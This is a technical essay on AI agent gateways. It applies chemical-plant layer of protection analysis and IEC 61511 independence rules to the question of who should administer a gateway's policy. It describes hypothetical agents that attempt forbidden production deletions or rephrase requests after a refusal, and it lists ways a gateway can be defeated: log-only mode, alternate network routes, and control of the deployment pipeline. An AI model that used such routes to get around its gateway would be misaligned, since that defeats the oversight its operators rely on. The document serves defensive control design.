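# Separate administration as an independence criterion for AI agent gateways

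## Agent gateways and the rules for counting a safeguard

An agent gateway is a service that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent acts on, and that can refuse its requests. The agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes in a goal, chooses a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Some tools only read logs or documents, but others restart servers or delete database rows, and for these a check that does not depend on the model's behaviour is clearly appealing. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that the model is not a security boundary and that every control must hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, give similar advice for X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory,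 where a wrong command can damage equipment. Gateways are already on the market, and *GatewayBench* (2026), a test platform, compares seven of them, including AgentCore from AWS and LiteLLM from BerriAI.

In process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants, a safeguard may count towards a claimed reduction in risk only if it works independently of whatever starts the accident and of the other safeguards in the same calculation. Whether a gateway can meet that rule depends partly on who runs it. Under separate administration, the people who configure the agent do not set the gateway's rules and cannot change them. Many organisations would find it simpler to have one team configure the agent and run the gateway, which raises the question of how much risk reduction that team could still claim.

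### One tool call, from agent to database

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a shared format in which an agent's software asks a server what tools it offers and then calls one by name. A sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, contains little more than a method ("tools/call"), the name of a tool and its arguments. Under the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained, so a checkpoint between the agent and the server can inspect the whole call. The protocol does not supply that checkpoint, and *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that the specification does not require the agent's software to run a safety check before it invokes a tool.

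Suppose a user asks a database agent to "clean up old records." *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) uses this phrase to show how an agent may mistake a request for permission to delete in bulk, and call a delete tool with a wildcard. Up to this point, only the agent configuration has shaped events. It consists of the model version, instructions, tools, credentials and permissions the agent was set up with.

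The call then leaves the agent's process and arrives at the gateway. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI Agent Gateway*, describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira. The agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile with every request. The gateway checks the key, then checks whether that profile may use the requested tool. If not, the gateway returns an error to the agent, adds an entry to the log and does not forward the call to the target system. If so, it takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing call, so the agent never holds it.

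Other gateways also examine the arguments. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a connector first translates the call into an action on a particular resource. The gateway then permits the call, denies it, or holds it for a decision from outside the agent. If no decision arrives, the gateway denies the call. The rules that determine these outcomes are the gateway policy. A permitted call must still satisfy the database's own access controls. The gateway supplements those controls and does not replace them, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes of its own tool gateway.

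Hiding a tool from an agent is a weaker measure than refusing calls to it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification lets a server shorten its tool list according to the caller's authorisation, but the agent may still be able to call a tool it cannot see. Tuskira's gateway therefore repeats the authorisation check when the agent calls a tool.

Agent configuration and gateway policy are not always separate in practice. In Tuskira's product, an administrator can tie each gateway key to one profile, but if nobody does, the agent's request determines which profile the gateway applies. Whoever writes the agent configuration then chooses the gateway policy without logging in to the gateway. Network restrictions also complicate the separation. Podala Narasimha's reference architecture gives the agent no direct route to the server cluster's control interface, and lets it reach only the gateway,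 the name service and one model endpoint. That restriction is in neither the agent's instructions nor the gateway's rules, and anyone who can relax it can create a way to bypass both.

### Layer of protection analysis

The method that process engineers use to count safeguards is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published the first textbook in 2001. An analysis takes one scenario at a time, which AIChE's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* defines as a single pair of cause and consequence. The analyst estimates how often the cause, or initiating event, occurs. For each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer (IPL), the analyst then estimates the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance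 that the safeguard fails when someone needs it. The rest is multiplication:

frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

If the answer exceeds the frequency the company tolerates, the plant needs another layer or a better one. Engineers often express the strength of a layer as a risk reduction factor (RRF), which is one divided by the PFD.

*LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) includes a worksheet for the rupture of a feed drum when hot liquid flows backwards out of a reactor. The initiating event, a false trip of the feed pumps, has a frequency of 0.1 a year. An automatic shut-off valve has a PFD of 0.1 and a pair of relief valves has a PFD of 0.001. Multiplying the three gives 0.00001 ruptures a year, well below the target of 0.0001. Two check valves in the main line are not counted because nobody inspects or tests them, and the operator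 is not counted because the drum can burst within seconds.

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer does not change the chance that another fails (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, *Cyber LOPA*, 2020). Bridges, Dowell and Massello, two of whom originated LOPA, write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that when the layers are not independent, the analyst cannot use the method and has to use fault trees or event trees, which can represent a shared cause.

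The same arithmetic applies to an agent. In this hypothetical case, with invented figures, an agent maintains a company's databases. It may rebuild indexes and delete test data, but it must never delete production data. About twice a year, it tries to do so anyway. Each attempt is a demand on the gateway, whose PFD is 0.01, equivalent to an RRF of 100. If the gateway is independent of whatever led to the attempts, it lets through 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 deletions a year, or one every fifty years on average. If the mistake that produced an attempt is also in the gateway policy, the 0.01 does not apply to that attempt, because the gateway will allow the deletion while applying its policy correctly.

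The 0.01 figure also depends on more than the software. Bridges and colleagues insist that the PFD covers everything inside the layer's boundary, including isolation valves and bypasses. Their example is the pressure relief valve. Companies that pooled their data found PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02 for the valve, but a chance of 0.01 to 0.04 that someone had left a block valve beside it closed, which makes the relief valve useless. A committee writing guidance for the CCPS therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves that it does better. An administrator can similarly disable a gateway by leaving it in a mode that logs forbidden calls without stopping them. If this happens for one week a year, and demands arrive at random, that week alone contributes a PFD of about 0.02, twice the figure in the example.

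Measurements of real gateways are scarce. Podala Narasimha reports none. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models and counted those in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In their main comparison, the rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. That is a reduction by a factor of nearly 300, but it can't be read as an RRF because a trial is not the same unit as a demand. The researchers also knew from the start what the gateway was supposed to stop, whereas a company writing a policy for its own databases may be wrong about that.

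### Seven attributes, and where administration enters

AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* requires that a layer be "designed and managed" to achieve seven core attributes, so a well-built device can fail to qualify because of how people manage it. The middle column below follows *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, and the right-hand column applies each attribute to the database example.

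| Attribute | Meaning in process safety | Applied to the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The layer works regardless of the initiating event and of failures in other layers | Whatever caused the forbidden call leaves the gateway unaffected |
| Functionality | The layer responds effectively, and in time, under real operating conditions | The gateway recognises a production deletion and refuses it before the database receives it |
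| Integrity | The layer achieves its claimed PFD | No more than one deletion in a hundred attempts gets through |
| Reliability | The layer operates to its specification for a stated period | The gateway keeps enforcing between one test and the next |
| Auditability | People can verify periodically that the layer works and that its maintenance is in order | Someone can inspect the policy, the logs and the test results |
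| Access security | Administrative and physical controls make unintentional or unauthorised changes less likely | Few people can alter the policy, the keys or the network route |
| Management of change | People review, document and approve a modification before it takes effect | A policy edit goes through review before the gateway loads it |

Who administers the gateway affects its independence, access security and management of change. If the agent team holds the gateway's administrator role, any change the team makes is authorised, so an access security control that looks only for unauthorised changes will miss the team's typing errors and any deliberate edits based on a misunderstanding. Management of change should catch the misunderstanding, but a review is a weak test if the reviewer made the same assumption when writing the agent's instructions.

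Process safety has an independence rule that comes close to the agent case. Bridges and Casarez disqualify a safeguard if an operator's error starts the scenario and the safeguard relies on the same operator to correct it. Bridges and colleagues extend this to the whole work group, so an operations shift, for example, may appear only once in a scenario. A team that misconfigures an agent and also maintains its gateway is in a similar position, but the rule concerns people who must act while the plant is running, whereas a gateway policy operates without its author present. Applying the rule to people who write and administer gateway policies therefore requires a further argument. The natural place to look for one is IEC 61511, the international standard on safety instrumented systems in the process industries.

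### Access and authorship

The statement that the same team runs both the agent and the gateway combines two facts, administrative access and authorship. Administrative access is the technical ability to change the gateway, its policy or anything its enforcement depends on. An auditor can establish it from lists of accounts, roles and network permissions. Authorship means deciding what the agent configuration or the gateway policy says, whoever enters the text. It is harder to see, and it matters because the rules reflect the author's beliefs about the database as well as the author's intentions.

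The invented company could get either one wrong without the other. In one case, a platform team holds the only login to the gateway. The agent team asks it to permit deletions in a schema called "archive", which the agent team believes contains only copies, and the platform team enters the rule. But the schema holds the only record of last year's invoices. The agent's instructions and the gateway policy both treat the archive as disposable, so the deletion goes through, even though nobody on the agent team had access to the gateway. In the reverse case, the finance department, which owns the data, sets the rules, and the agent team administers the gateway. The finance department knows about the invoices, so its rule protects them until an engineer in a hurry switches it off to finish a job.

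Millstone and colleagues offer a partial remedy that covers access. Their gateway has two tiers of policy. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and an agent builder can narrow that grant but not widen it, which they prove under stated conditions. The proof takes the owner's policy as given. They exclude malicious policy authors from their threat model and leave a human responsible for choosing the right maximum. If the owner simply asks the agent team what the maximum should be, every condition of the proof is still met, but the agent team has in effect written the owner's policy.

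Running the gateway outside the agent's process settles neither matter. It does fix one weakness, since *Governed MCP* notes that one line of code can disable a safety library loaded by the agent's own process. But a process boundary limits what the agent's code can reach while it runs, not who holds the administrator's password. In Podala Narasimha's threat model, the gateway and its policy engine are among the components assumed to be trustworthy. Chemical plants face a similar problem with separate hardware. The basic process control system (BPCS), which corresponds to the agent, runs the plant in normal operation, and a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts it down in an emergency. Tantawy and colleagues show that a data link between the two is enough to break the independence assumption for cyber attacks, because an intruder who takes over the BPCS can use the link to reach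 the SIS.

Checks that share an author can fail together even when nothing connects them. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes a single policy source from which a compiler generates the checks in the agent's workflow, in the gateway and at the tools. This is sensible, because three teams that maintain three copies by hand will eventually update two and forget the third. But a mistake in the source reaches all three checks at once, even if they run in separate processes or on separate machines.

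## What IEC 61511 says about independence

Process engineers call it a common cause failure when one mistake disables several safeguards at once. IEC 61511 sets rules for limiting such failures in safety instrumented systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2003 as the process industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and issued a second edition in 2016. Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 2 contains the guidance. India adopted the first edition unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces Parts 1 and 2 in separate volumes, both titled *Functional safety* (2003).

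In a podcast recorded in January 2025 by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, reads clauses 9.3 and 9.4 of the 2016 edition aloud and explains them. He has contributed to ISA 84, the corresponding American committee, since 1994. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) reviewed the wider changes shortly before the edition was published.

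Neither edition is about AI agents, but the 2003 scope lets companies apply the standard to protecting assets as well as people, which makes it slightly more relevant to a company's databases. In Part 1, the requirements use the word "shall", while the notes beneath them are explanatory and not binding.

### The limit on credit for an ordinary control system

A basic process control system often does some protective work. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes in a firebox. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The safety instrumented system responds by cutting off the fuel, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many plants first have the control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame. This makes the plant safer, and the company will want to count it as risk reduction.

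Clause 9.4.2 of the 2003 edition allows a risk reduction factor below 10 for such a function. Its 2016 counterpart, clause 9.3.2, allows a factor of 10 or less, which Derbyshire describes as catching up with common practice. Under the 2003 text, a company that wants to claim more risk reduction must build the control system to the standard's own requirements. It can't get the same benefit by assuming that the control system rarely fails, because clause 8.2.2 bars the analyst from assuming a dangerous failure rate better than 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure in eleven years.

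The counterpart in an agent deployment is a check that is part of the agent. The database agent might have an instruction never to delete production data and a routine in its software that requires confirmation before any deletion. By analogy, the company could credit the routine with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, and it could not avoid that limit by declaring the model too reliable to attempt a deletion.

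The limit may apply to the gateway too. Part 2 lets companies claim a factor below 10 from instrumented systems in general without complying with the standard, and higher factors fall under its safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers factors above 10 and up to 100, SIL 2 goes up to 1,000, and SIL 4, the highest, goes up to 100,000. The database gateway's claimed factor of 100 is therefore at the top of SIL 1. If its owner has not followed a comparable set of rules, a strict analogy reduces the claim to about 10, and the forecast changes from one lost production table every fifty years to one every five years.

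Part 2 advises a company to justify even the small claim by its procedures for configuring, modifying, operating and maintaining the control system, and to provide access security and change management. An agent team that can change its gateway without any procedure would have trouble justifying a factor of 10.

The 2016 edition also limits how many such layers a company may count. Clause 9.3.4 allows only one further layer to run through the control system if that system starts the sequence of events, and two if something else does. If the heater loses flow because its flow controller failed, the company may count either the burner turndown or an operator's response to an alarm that the control system displays. If the cause is a failed pump outside the control system, it may count both. Kenexis reports that fault tree analysis supports the rule, because two layers that share only the central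 processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000.

In the database example, the agent configuration starts the sequence. If the agent team ran the gateway as part of the agent's set-up, the company could count the risk reduction from either the confirmation routine or the gateway, but could not multiply the two.

### Separation of the two systems

Clause 11.2.4 of the 2003 edition applies when a company does not intend to qualify its control system under the standard, which is usually the case. The company must then design the control system to be separate and independent enough that it does not compromise the safety system. The notes allow the two systems to exchange operating information, and even share devices, if a control system failure cannot disable a safety function.

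Part 2 gives four reasons for keeping the systems apart:

- Separation reduces the effect of the control system on the safety system, especially through shared equipment. If one valve serves for both control and shutdown, a stuck valve disables the shutdown as well.
- Engineers keep the freedom to change, test and maintain the control system without following the stricter rules for safety systems.
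- Validation and assessment of the safety system become easier.
- If the systems are combined, the company may have to limit access to the control system's programming and configuration in order to satisfy the rules for modifying the safety system.

Access is the reason that applies most directly to agents. A team that runs an agent will want to reword its instructions, change the model version and add tools as the work requires. If the gateway policy is in the same repository as the instructions, under the same permissions, the company has to either put every change of wording through the gateway's approval procedure, which will frustrate the team, or let people edit the policy as casually as the instructions. Separate administration avoids that choice. The difference in pace is already large in chemical plants, where control systems generally change far more often than safety systems, according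 to *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from the 61508 Association, a British industry group.

The agent team still has to control its own changes when the gateway is administered separately. According to a note in Part 2, uncontrolled modifications to the control system can increase the demand on the safety system. If new instructions raised the number of attempted deletions from two a year to twenty, for example, the same gateway would let through ten times as many.

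In the 2003 edition, note 2 to clause 11.2.2 comes closest to addressing administrative access. The clause covers safety systems that also run non-safety functions, and it requires the company to treat all hardware and software that could harm a safety function as part of the safety system. According to the note, adequate independence means that neither a failure of a non-safety function nor programming access to its software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function, which is one that could leave the system unable to act when needed.

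Many gateways are mixed systems of this kind. Tuskira's refuses calls, but it also attaches credentials and writes logs. Under the test in note 2, an engineer with permission to change the log format must not be able to use that permission to stop the refusals. The test depends on what the access makes possible, not on whether the engineer is careful or has ever tried. Strictly, the note covers only functions inside one safety system, so applying it to an agent team with a login to the gateway extends it. The extension seems fair because the team's access may reach the policy directly.

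Two systems can also depend on one source of information. Part 2 describes a tank whose controller and safety system read the same level sensor. If the sensor wrongly reads low, the controller opens the inlet valve to fill the tank, and the safety system does not intervene because it receives the same low reading. Clause 11.2.10 permits such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to the guidance, this is difficult to confirm for a single shared sensor, even at SIL 1.

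An inventory that labels each database schema as "test" or "production" could play the same role as that sensor. If the agent checks the label before deleting a schema and the gateway checks the same label before deciding whether to block the deletion, one wrong label leads the agent to attempt the deletion and the gateway to allow it. Having a separate team run the gateway does not remove the problem if that team takes the labels from an inventory that the agent team maintains.

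### Interfaces for operators and engineers

Clause 11.7 of the 2003 edition specifies different interfaces for the people who run a plant and those who program its safety system. The right-hand column below applies these requirements to a gateway.

| Interface | Requirement in the 2003 edition | Gateway counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | Shows critical status information, which may include bypasses, and prevents changes to the safety program; bypass switches need a key lock or password | Staff who supervise the agent can see refusals and whether enforcement is on, but cannot edit the policy from that screen |
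| Maintenance and engineering interface | Protects access to programs, data, tests and bypasses; must not serve as the operator interface | The policy editor and the switch to log-only mode have their own permissions, apart from the everyday console |
| Communication interface | A failure of the link must not stop the safety system from bringing the plant to a safe state | A missing or malformed message from the agent leads to a refusal |

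The control system sometimes sends the safety system an instruction. In batch production, for example, the safety system may need different limits for each recipe, and the operator selects the recipe on the control system's screen. Clause 11.7.1.5 allows writing only to particular variables, and recommends equipment or procedures to confirm that the safety system has received the right selection. A note adds that if people select options or bypasses in the control system and download them to the safety system, a fault in the control system may prevent the safety system from acting. The control system then becomes safety related itself.

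Tuskira's gateway has a similar feature, because the agent's request can choose the profile unless the gateway key is tied to one. By the reasoning of clause 11.7.1.5, this makes the agent configuration safety related, and changes to it would need the same care as changes to the gateway policy. Tying the key to one profile avoids this and is far less work.

All of these rules govern what a given login can do. They do not prevent one person from holding both logins.

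### Shared causes

Clause 9.5 of the 2003 edition requires the company to assess whether its protection layers could fail together, or fail together with the control system. The likelihood of such failures must be "sufficiently low" compared with the integrity the layers are supposed to provide. The assessment may be qualitative or quantitative and must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes of failure.

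Part 2 shows that multiplying the risk reduction factors of two layers can be misleading if the layers are not independent. Its example is a safety system with three transmitters and three processors, each voting two out of three, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The system's PFD is 0.000305, equivalent to a risk reduction factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors of two such systems gives more than ten million. Part 2 calls that result incorrect because the systems may use similar technology, their designers may have worked from the same functional specification, and the same kinds of human error in programming, installation and maintenance can affect both. Corrosion, lightning or a frozen air line could also disable both systems.

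A risk reduction factor of ten million requires that a shared failure disable both systems on no more than one demand in ten million. Few people would claim that a specification written by colleagues causes shared failures that rarely. The guidance suggests pairing the first system with a much simpler one, made of a single switch, relay logic and a single valve, with a factor of about 130. The theoretical product falls to about 430,000, and the guidance expects the real figure to be somewhat lower because some common causes remain. The second system is much weaker than the first, but it works differently, so fewer faults are likely to disable both.

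The same reasoning applies to an agent and its gateway, or to two gateways in a row. If an engineer drafts the agent's instructions and the gateway policy from one description of the database, that description is their common functional specification. Two gateways whose policies are drafted from the same description also share a specification, even if they come from different vendors. Part 2 similarly notes that pressure sensors from different manufacturers offer some diversity, but that its value may be limited if the sensors connect to the process through the same type of fitting.

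The guidance describes benefits of both identical separation, in which the control and safety systems are separate but use the same technology, and diverse separation, in which the technologies differ. Identical separation protects against random failures. It can also reduce maintenance errors, particularly where diverse separation would mean using equipment that is new to the organisation. The guidance accepts identical separation for SIL 1 to SIL 3, provided that the company considers common causes of failure and makes them less likely. Diverse separation also reduces systematic faults, which matters most at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

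That concession favours companies that want to keep things simple. If the agent team already knows one policy language well, using a second one for the gateway may cause more mistakes than it prevents. But the concession concerns technology, and two administrators who use the same language can still have different permissions and information about the data.

### The outside assessor

Before a plant introduces the hazard, clause 5.2.6.1 of the 2003 edition requires a functional safety assessment, in which a team judges whether the safety system achieves what it should. The team must include at least one senior, competent person who was not involved in the project design team. Part 2 explains that an outsider makes the assessment more objective, and that seniority helps to ensure that people act on the outsider's concerns. The assessor may come from another part of the company if that part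 has its own management and resources. (IEC 61508 grades the independence of assessors more finely.)

For the database agent, the equivalent assessment would take place just before it receives credentials for the production system. A senior person who neither configured the agent nor wrote the gateway policy would examine the hazards, the policy and the arrangements for changing it. Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition adds periodic assessments during operation, and considers this a major change for operating companies. An agent that receives a new model version every few months would need these assessments at least as much as a chemical plant does.

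The scope of an outside review matters as much as who carries it out. Under Part 2, an auditor uses the records to check that competent people followed the procedures, whereas an assessor judges whether their decisions were adequate. For the "archive" schema, an auditor would find a request from the agent team, an approval and a correctly entered rule, but not that the schema held the only copy of last year's invoices. An assessor who only compared the rule with the agent team's specification would also miss this. To discover it, the assessor would have to ask the finance department about the schema.

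### Whether the standard requires separate teams

The clauses of the 2003 edition on credit, common causes, separation, interfaces and assessment do not require different people to write the control program and the safety program. According to its scope, the standard sets requirements but leaves who must carry them out to safety planning and national regulations. It does require controls on access to the safety system, an assessment of common causes (which include human error, according to the guidance), and some assessment from outside the design team.

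On this reading, one team could write both programs and still comply if it could show that shared mistakes were rare enough to support the claimed risk reduction. This becomes harder as the claim increases. A mistake that affects both programs on one demand in fifty has little effect on a claimed factor of 10, but it rules out a factor of 1,000 because the true factor could not exceed 50. A team that makes a large claim may therefore find that separate authorship is the only practical way to support it, although no clause explicitly requires it.

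The 61508 Association takes a somewhat stricter view. It warns that when the two systems are closely integrated, the same person or team may engineer, modify and maintain both. It says the company then needs to take more care over independence, and gives separate documentation, teams and procedures as examples of what is in line with IEC 61511. Elsewhere, it calls separate design teams for the two systems "preferable", a word engineers do not normally use for an obligation. This is good evidence of what experienced practitioners would like to see, but it does not make separate teams a requirement of the standard.

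The 2016 edition comes closer to addressing administration. Clause 9.3.5 requires each layer in the control system to be independent enough of the initiating source, and of the other such layer, to support the claimed risk reduction. As Kenexis reads it out, a note on what an assessment can consider lists processors and input modules, but also application programming, program databases, engineering tools and bypass tools. A note to clause 9.4, which covers protection layers generally, also mentions the means of bypass. Marszal gives the example of a single switch that bypasses several devices, so one person who forgets to restore it leaves them all disabled.

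An administrator acts through the tools listed in the note. A console that edits both the agent's instructions and the gateway policy is an engineering tool in the note's sense, and a single "disable all checks" setting is a bypass tool. Because the note lists tools and not people, it gives an assessor good reason to question two teams that share a console, but less reason to question one team that uses two consoles. The standard covers the beliefs shared within that one team only through the general duty to assess common causes. Clauses 9.3 and 9.4 of the 2016 edition therefore strengthen the case for separate access but do not require separate authorship.

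Derbyshire reports that the second edition also has a new requirement, in clause 8.2.4, for a security risk assessment of the safety system, and criticises the draft for identifying threats without saying how to deal with them in later phases. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the differences between the editions, lists security risk among the changes to the design clause and change management among the changes to the clause on managing functional safety. A company citing the current standard should therefore check the wording of clauses 5 and 11 in the 2016 text rather than rely on the 2003 wording.

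### Where the comparison with a gateway is weak

According to the 61508 Association, systems that combine process control and safety functions come with third-party certification to IEC 61508, which attests that the manufacturer has dealt with common-cause failures in the hardware and system design. Agent gateways have no equivalent certification, so a buyer who knows that a gateway is a separate product still knows little about how it fails.

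The failures also differ in kind. Part 1 distinguishes random hardware failures, which occur at rates that engineers can predict across many components, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design, procedure or document responsible. Specification and software errors are systematic. A gateway's hardware can also fail, but if the gateway is the only route to the database, a failed server safely blocks the deletion. The failures that let deletions through will mostly be wrong rules, missing rules and enforcement that somebody has switched off.

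According to a note in the 2003 definitions, systematic safety integrity cannot usually be quantified. This weakens any claim that a gateway has a PFD of 0.01. The figure may be a reasonable judgement or a summary of tests, but it is not as well founded as a failure rate for a valve. To control systematic failures, the standard relies largely on competent people, reviews, tests and controlled modifications, which clauses 16 and 17 govern once the plant is running. How a gateway is administered is therefore a large part of the evidence that it works.

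Frequent demands cause another difficulty, because the PFD suits safety functions that are rarely needed. If demands come more than once a year, the preferred target in the 2003 edition is normally the rate of dangerous failures per hour, because the next demand will soon expose any fault. The database agent, with two attempts a year, already exceeds that threshold, and a busier agent could far exceed it. According to the definitions, the accident rate will then be no higher than the failure rate, but this holds only if each fault causes one accident before someone repairs it. A wrong rule could allow repeated deletions until somebody noticed.

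Under clause 11.2.7, once a plant's safety system has brought the process to a safe state, the process normally stays there until someone resets the system. A gateway that only returns an error leaves the agent running, and the agent may try another tool or rephrase the request. The gateway would be closer to a plant's safety system if it suspended the agent after a forbidden call until a person released it.

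The 2003 edition contains an awkward provision for any gateway that uses a model to judge whether a request is dangerous. Clause 11.5.5.6 concerns the logic solver, the part of a safety system that takes in readings and decides whether to act. If a company wants to use a programmable logic solver at SIL 2 based on its record in earlier service, a formal assessment must show, among other things, that the system "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration".

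The exclusion does not mention logic solvers that comply with IEC 61508 directly, and the separate conditions for SIL 1 do not repeat it. A gateway with a claimed risk reduction factor of 100 would be within SIL 1. But those conditions include understanding the unsafe failure modes and having a good history of use in safety applications, and a language model that reads free text would struggle to meet either. If the gateway uses the same model as the agent, wording that misled the agent may well mislead the gateway too, much as one faulty sensor gives false readings to both a controller and its safety system. A gateway that applies fixed rules to the most important deletions, with a model as an additional check, would be easier to defend.

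## Who is able to change the gateway

People who cannot edit a gateway's policy may still be able to change what the gateway allows. An engineer with no login to the gateway may control the network rule that sends the agent's traffic through it, or the script that installs new policy files. Under the note on programming access in IEC 61511, the test is what a login makes possible. For a gateway, that test has to cover everything the gateway depends on to refuse a request. In the 2017 Triton intrusion, the intruders could reach and reprogram a petrochemical plant's safety system even though it was separate equipment.

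### Tracing administrative access

A reviewer can find everyone with administrative access in five steps, starting from one forbidden action, as in a layer of protection analysis.

1. List everything that has to be right for the gateway to refuse the action. The table below gives ten items to start from.
2. For each item, list every identity that can write to it directly. An identity may be a person, a group, an agent or a service account, which is a login that software uses.
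3. Add every identity that could obtain that right alone, for example by granting itself a role, by joining a group it manages, or by controlling a program that already has the right. Repeat this for the new names until no more appear.
4. Make the same list for the agent configuration.
5. Replace each account with the people and agents who use it, and compare the two lists. Anyone on both lists can change both sides.

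Steps 2 and 3 amount to following arrows on a diagram. The reviewer draws an arrow from an identity to each item it can change, and to each other identity whose rights it can use or alter. Let R(x) be everything the arrows lead to from identity x, let A be the items that make up the agent configuration, and let G be the items on which the gateway depends. Then x has access to both sides if

R(x) ∩ A ≠ ∅ and R(x) ∩ G ≠ ∅

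which means that R(x) contains at least one item from each set. If a change takes effect only after a second person approves it, neither person gets an arrow alone, provided that the approval procedure works.

| Item | What the gateway's enforcement takes from it |
|---|---|
| Policy text | The rules, and whether the gateway enforces them or only logs |
| Tool catalogue | Which tools exist, and any labels that the rules refer to |
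| Identity and role mappings | Which agent is calling, and which rules apply to it |
| Stored credentials | The real passwords and keys, of which the agent should have no copy |
| Gateway software | How the gateway reads the rules and combines them |
| Network rule | The assurance that the agent has no other route to its tools |
| Exemption lists | The agents, tools or periods to which the rules do not apply |
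| Logs | The evidence of refusals and edits; a gap hides a failure but does not cause one |
| Deployment pipeline | The version of the policy and software that the gateway loads |
| Cloud account administration | The power to hand out every other right in this table |

Control over the tool catalogue is easy to overlook. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* describes rules that depend on whether a tool is labelled "read-only" or "destructive", so whoever sets the labels can change the gateway's decisions without editing the policy text.

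An engineer who upgrades the gateway software can also change the effective policy without editing it. According to *Targeting and merging*, part of the documentation for the open-source gateway agentgateway, versions up to 1.4 dropped every AI setting in a central policy if the target system had even one of its own. Version 1.5 merges the two sets of settings field by field, so a prompt filter that previously did nothing may start to work. In this case, the upgrade may well make the gateway stricter.

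Some rights can only make a gateway refuse more calls. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that a gateway denies every tool call if its own account lacks permission to evaluate the policy. An engineer who removes that permission by mistake stops the agent's work but doesn't allow a forbidden deletion. The reviewer can mark whether each right can relax enforcement or only tighten it, and focus mostly on those that can relax it.

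Job titles are a poor substitute for step 5. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server platform, distinguishes platform engineers, tool developers and AI security engineers, but adds that the security engineer sometimes wears "multiple hats". In a small company, one person may well do all three jobs and have a separate account for each.

### The database agent's pipeline

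Suppose the security team at the invented company now owns the gateway's policy files, in a repository that nobody else can edit. A deployment pipeline, a program that tests and installs files, delivers each new version to the gateway. Google recommends a pipeline for agent policies because its checks catch typing errors and invalid references before they reach the gateway. The agent team already runs a pipeline for its own software, so the company uses that one.

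| Item | Who can write to it directly | Who else can obtain the right | Does this include the agent team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text in the repository | Security team | Nobody | No |
| Deployment pipeline | Agent team | Cloud administrators | Yes |
| Policy loaded in the gateway | The pipeline's service account | Agent team, through the pipeline | Yes |
| Stored database credentials | Security team | Cloud administrators | No |
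| Network rule | Network team | Cloud administrators | No |
| Cloud account administration | Two cloud administrators | Nobody | No |

Only the security team edits its files, but its separation from the agent team is nominal because the agent team decides what the pipeline does with those files. This includes which version the pipeline installs, on which gateway, and whether that gateway enforces the rules or only logs. An engineer who copies test settings into production could leave the real gateway in log-only mode, and nothing in the repository would look wrong.

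The simplest fix is for the security team to take over installing policies, using its own service account, while the agent team keeps the rest of the pipeline. Alternatively, the security team can sign each policy file with a cryptographic key, and the gateway can refuse any file without a current signature. The agent team could then delay a policy but not alter it. The reviewer then has to add the signing key and the setting that requires signatures to the list, and trace who can change them.

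Neither repair affects the two cloud administrators, who can reach everything, including both the agent and the gateway. Separate administration concerns the people who configure the agent, however, so an administrator who could configure it but never does is a smaller problem than an agent engineer with a key to the pipeline. The company can keep the administrators off the agent team and keep their number small. It can also put the gateway in a second cloud account with different administrators, but this costs more and is probably worth it only if the company claims a large risk reduction.

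### How current gateways divide the rights

The products on sale mostly allow a company to separate these rights, but several leave them together until someone changes the defaults.

AWS gives two accounts of who writes policy for its AgentCore gateway. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AWS expects security, compliance and operations teams to define the rules without modifying the agent's code. The product guide, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes developers creating the policies and attaching them to gateways. Both can be true, because who can write policy depends on how each customer assigns permissions in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM).

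AWS's sample administrator role lets its holder create, update and delete gateways, the tools behind them, and the policies, but it does not cover the agents' own runtime. The sample lists gateway management and policy management as separate blocks, so a customer could give them to different people. Even then, the right to update a gateway still matters, because the policies take effect through their attachment to that gateway. AWS also recommends separate roles for the gateway's software and its administrators, but this does not separate the agent team from the policy.

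AWS offers a ready-made permissions policy that grants full access to AgentCore, for customers who would rather not set up custom permissions. An engineer who builds agents with that policy can also change the gateway that constrains those agents. This is understandable for a trial, but a company that uses the same policy in production leaves the developer in control of the gateway's rules.

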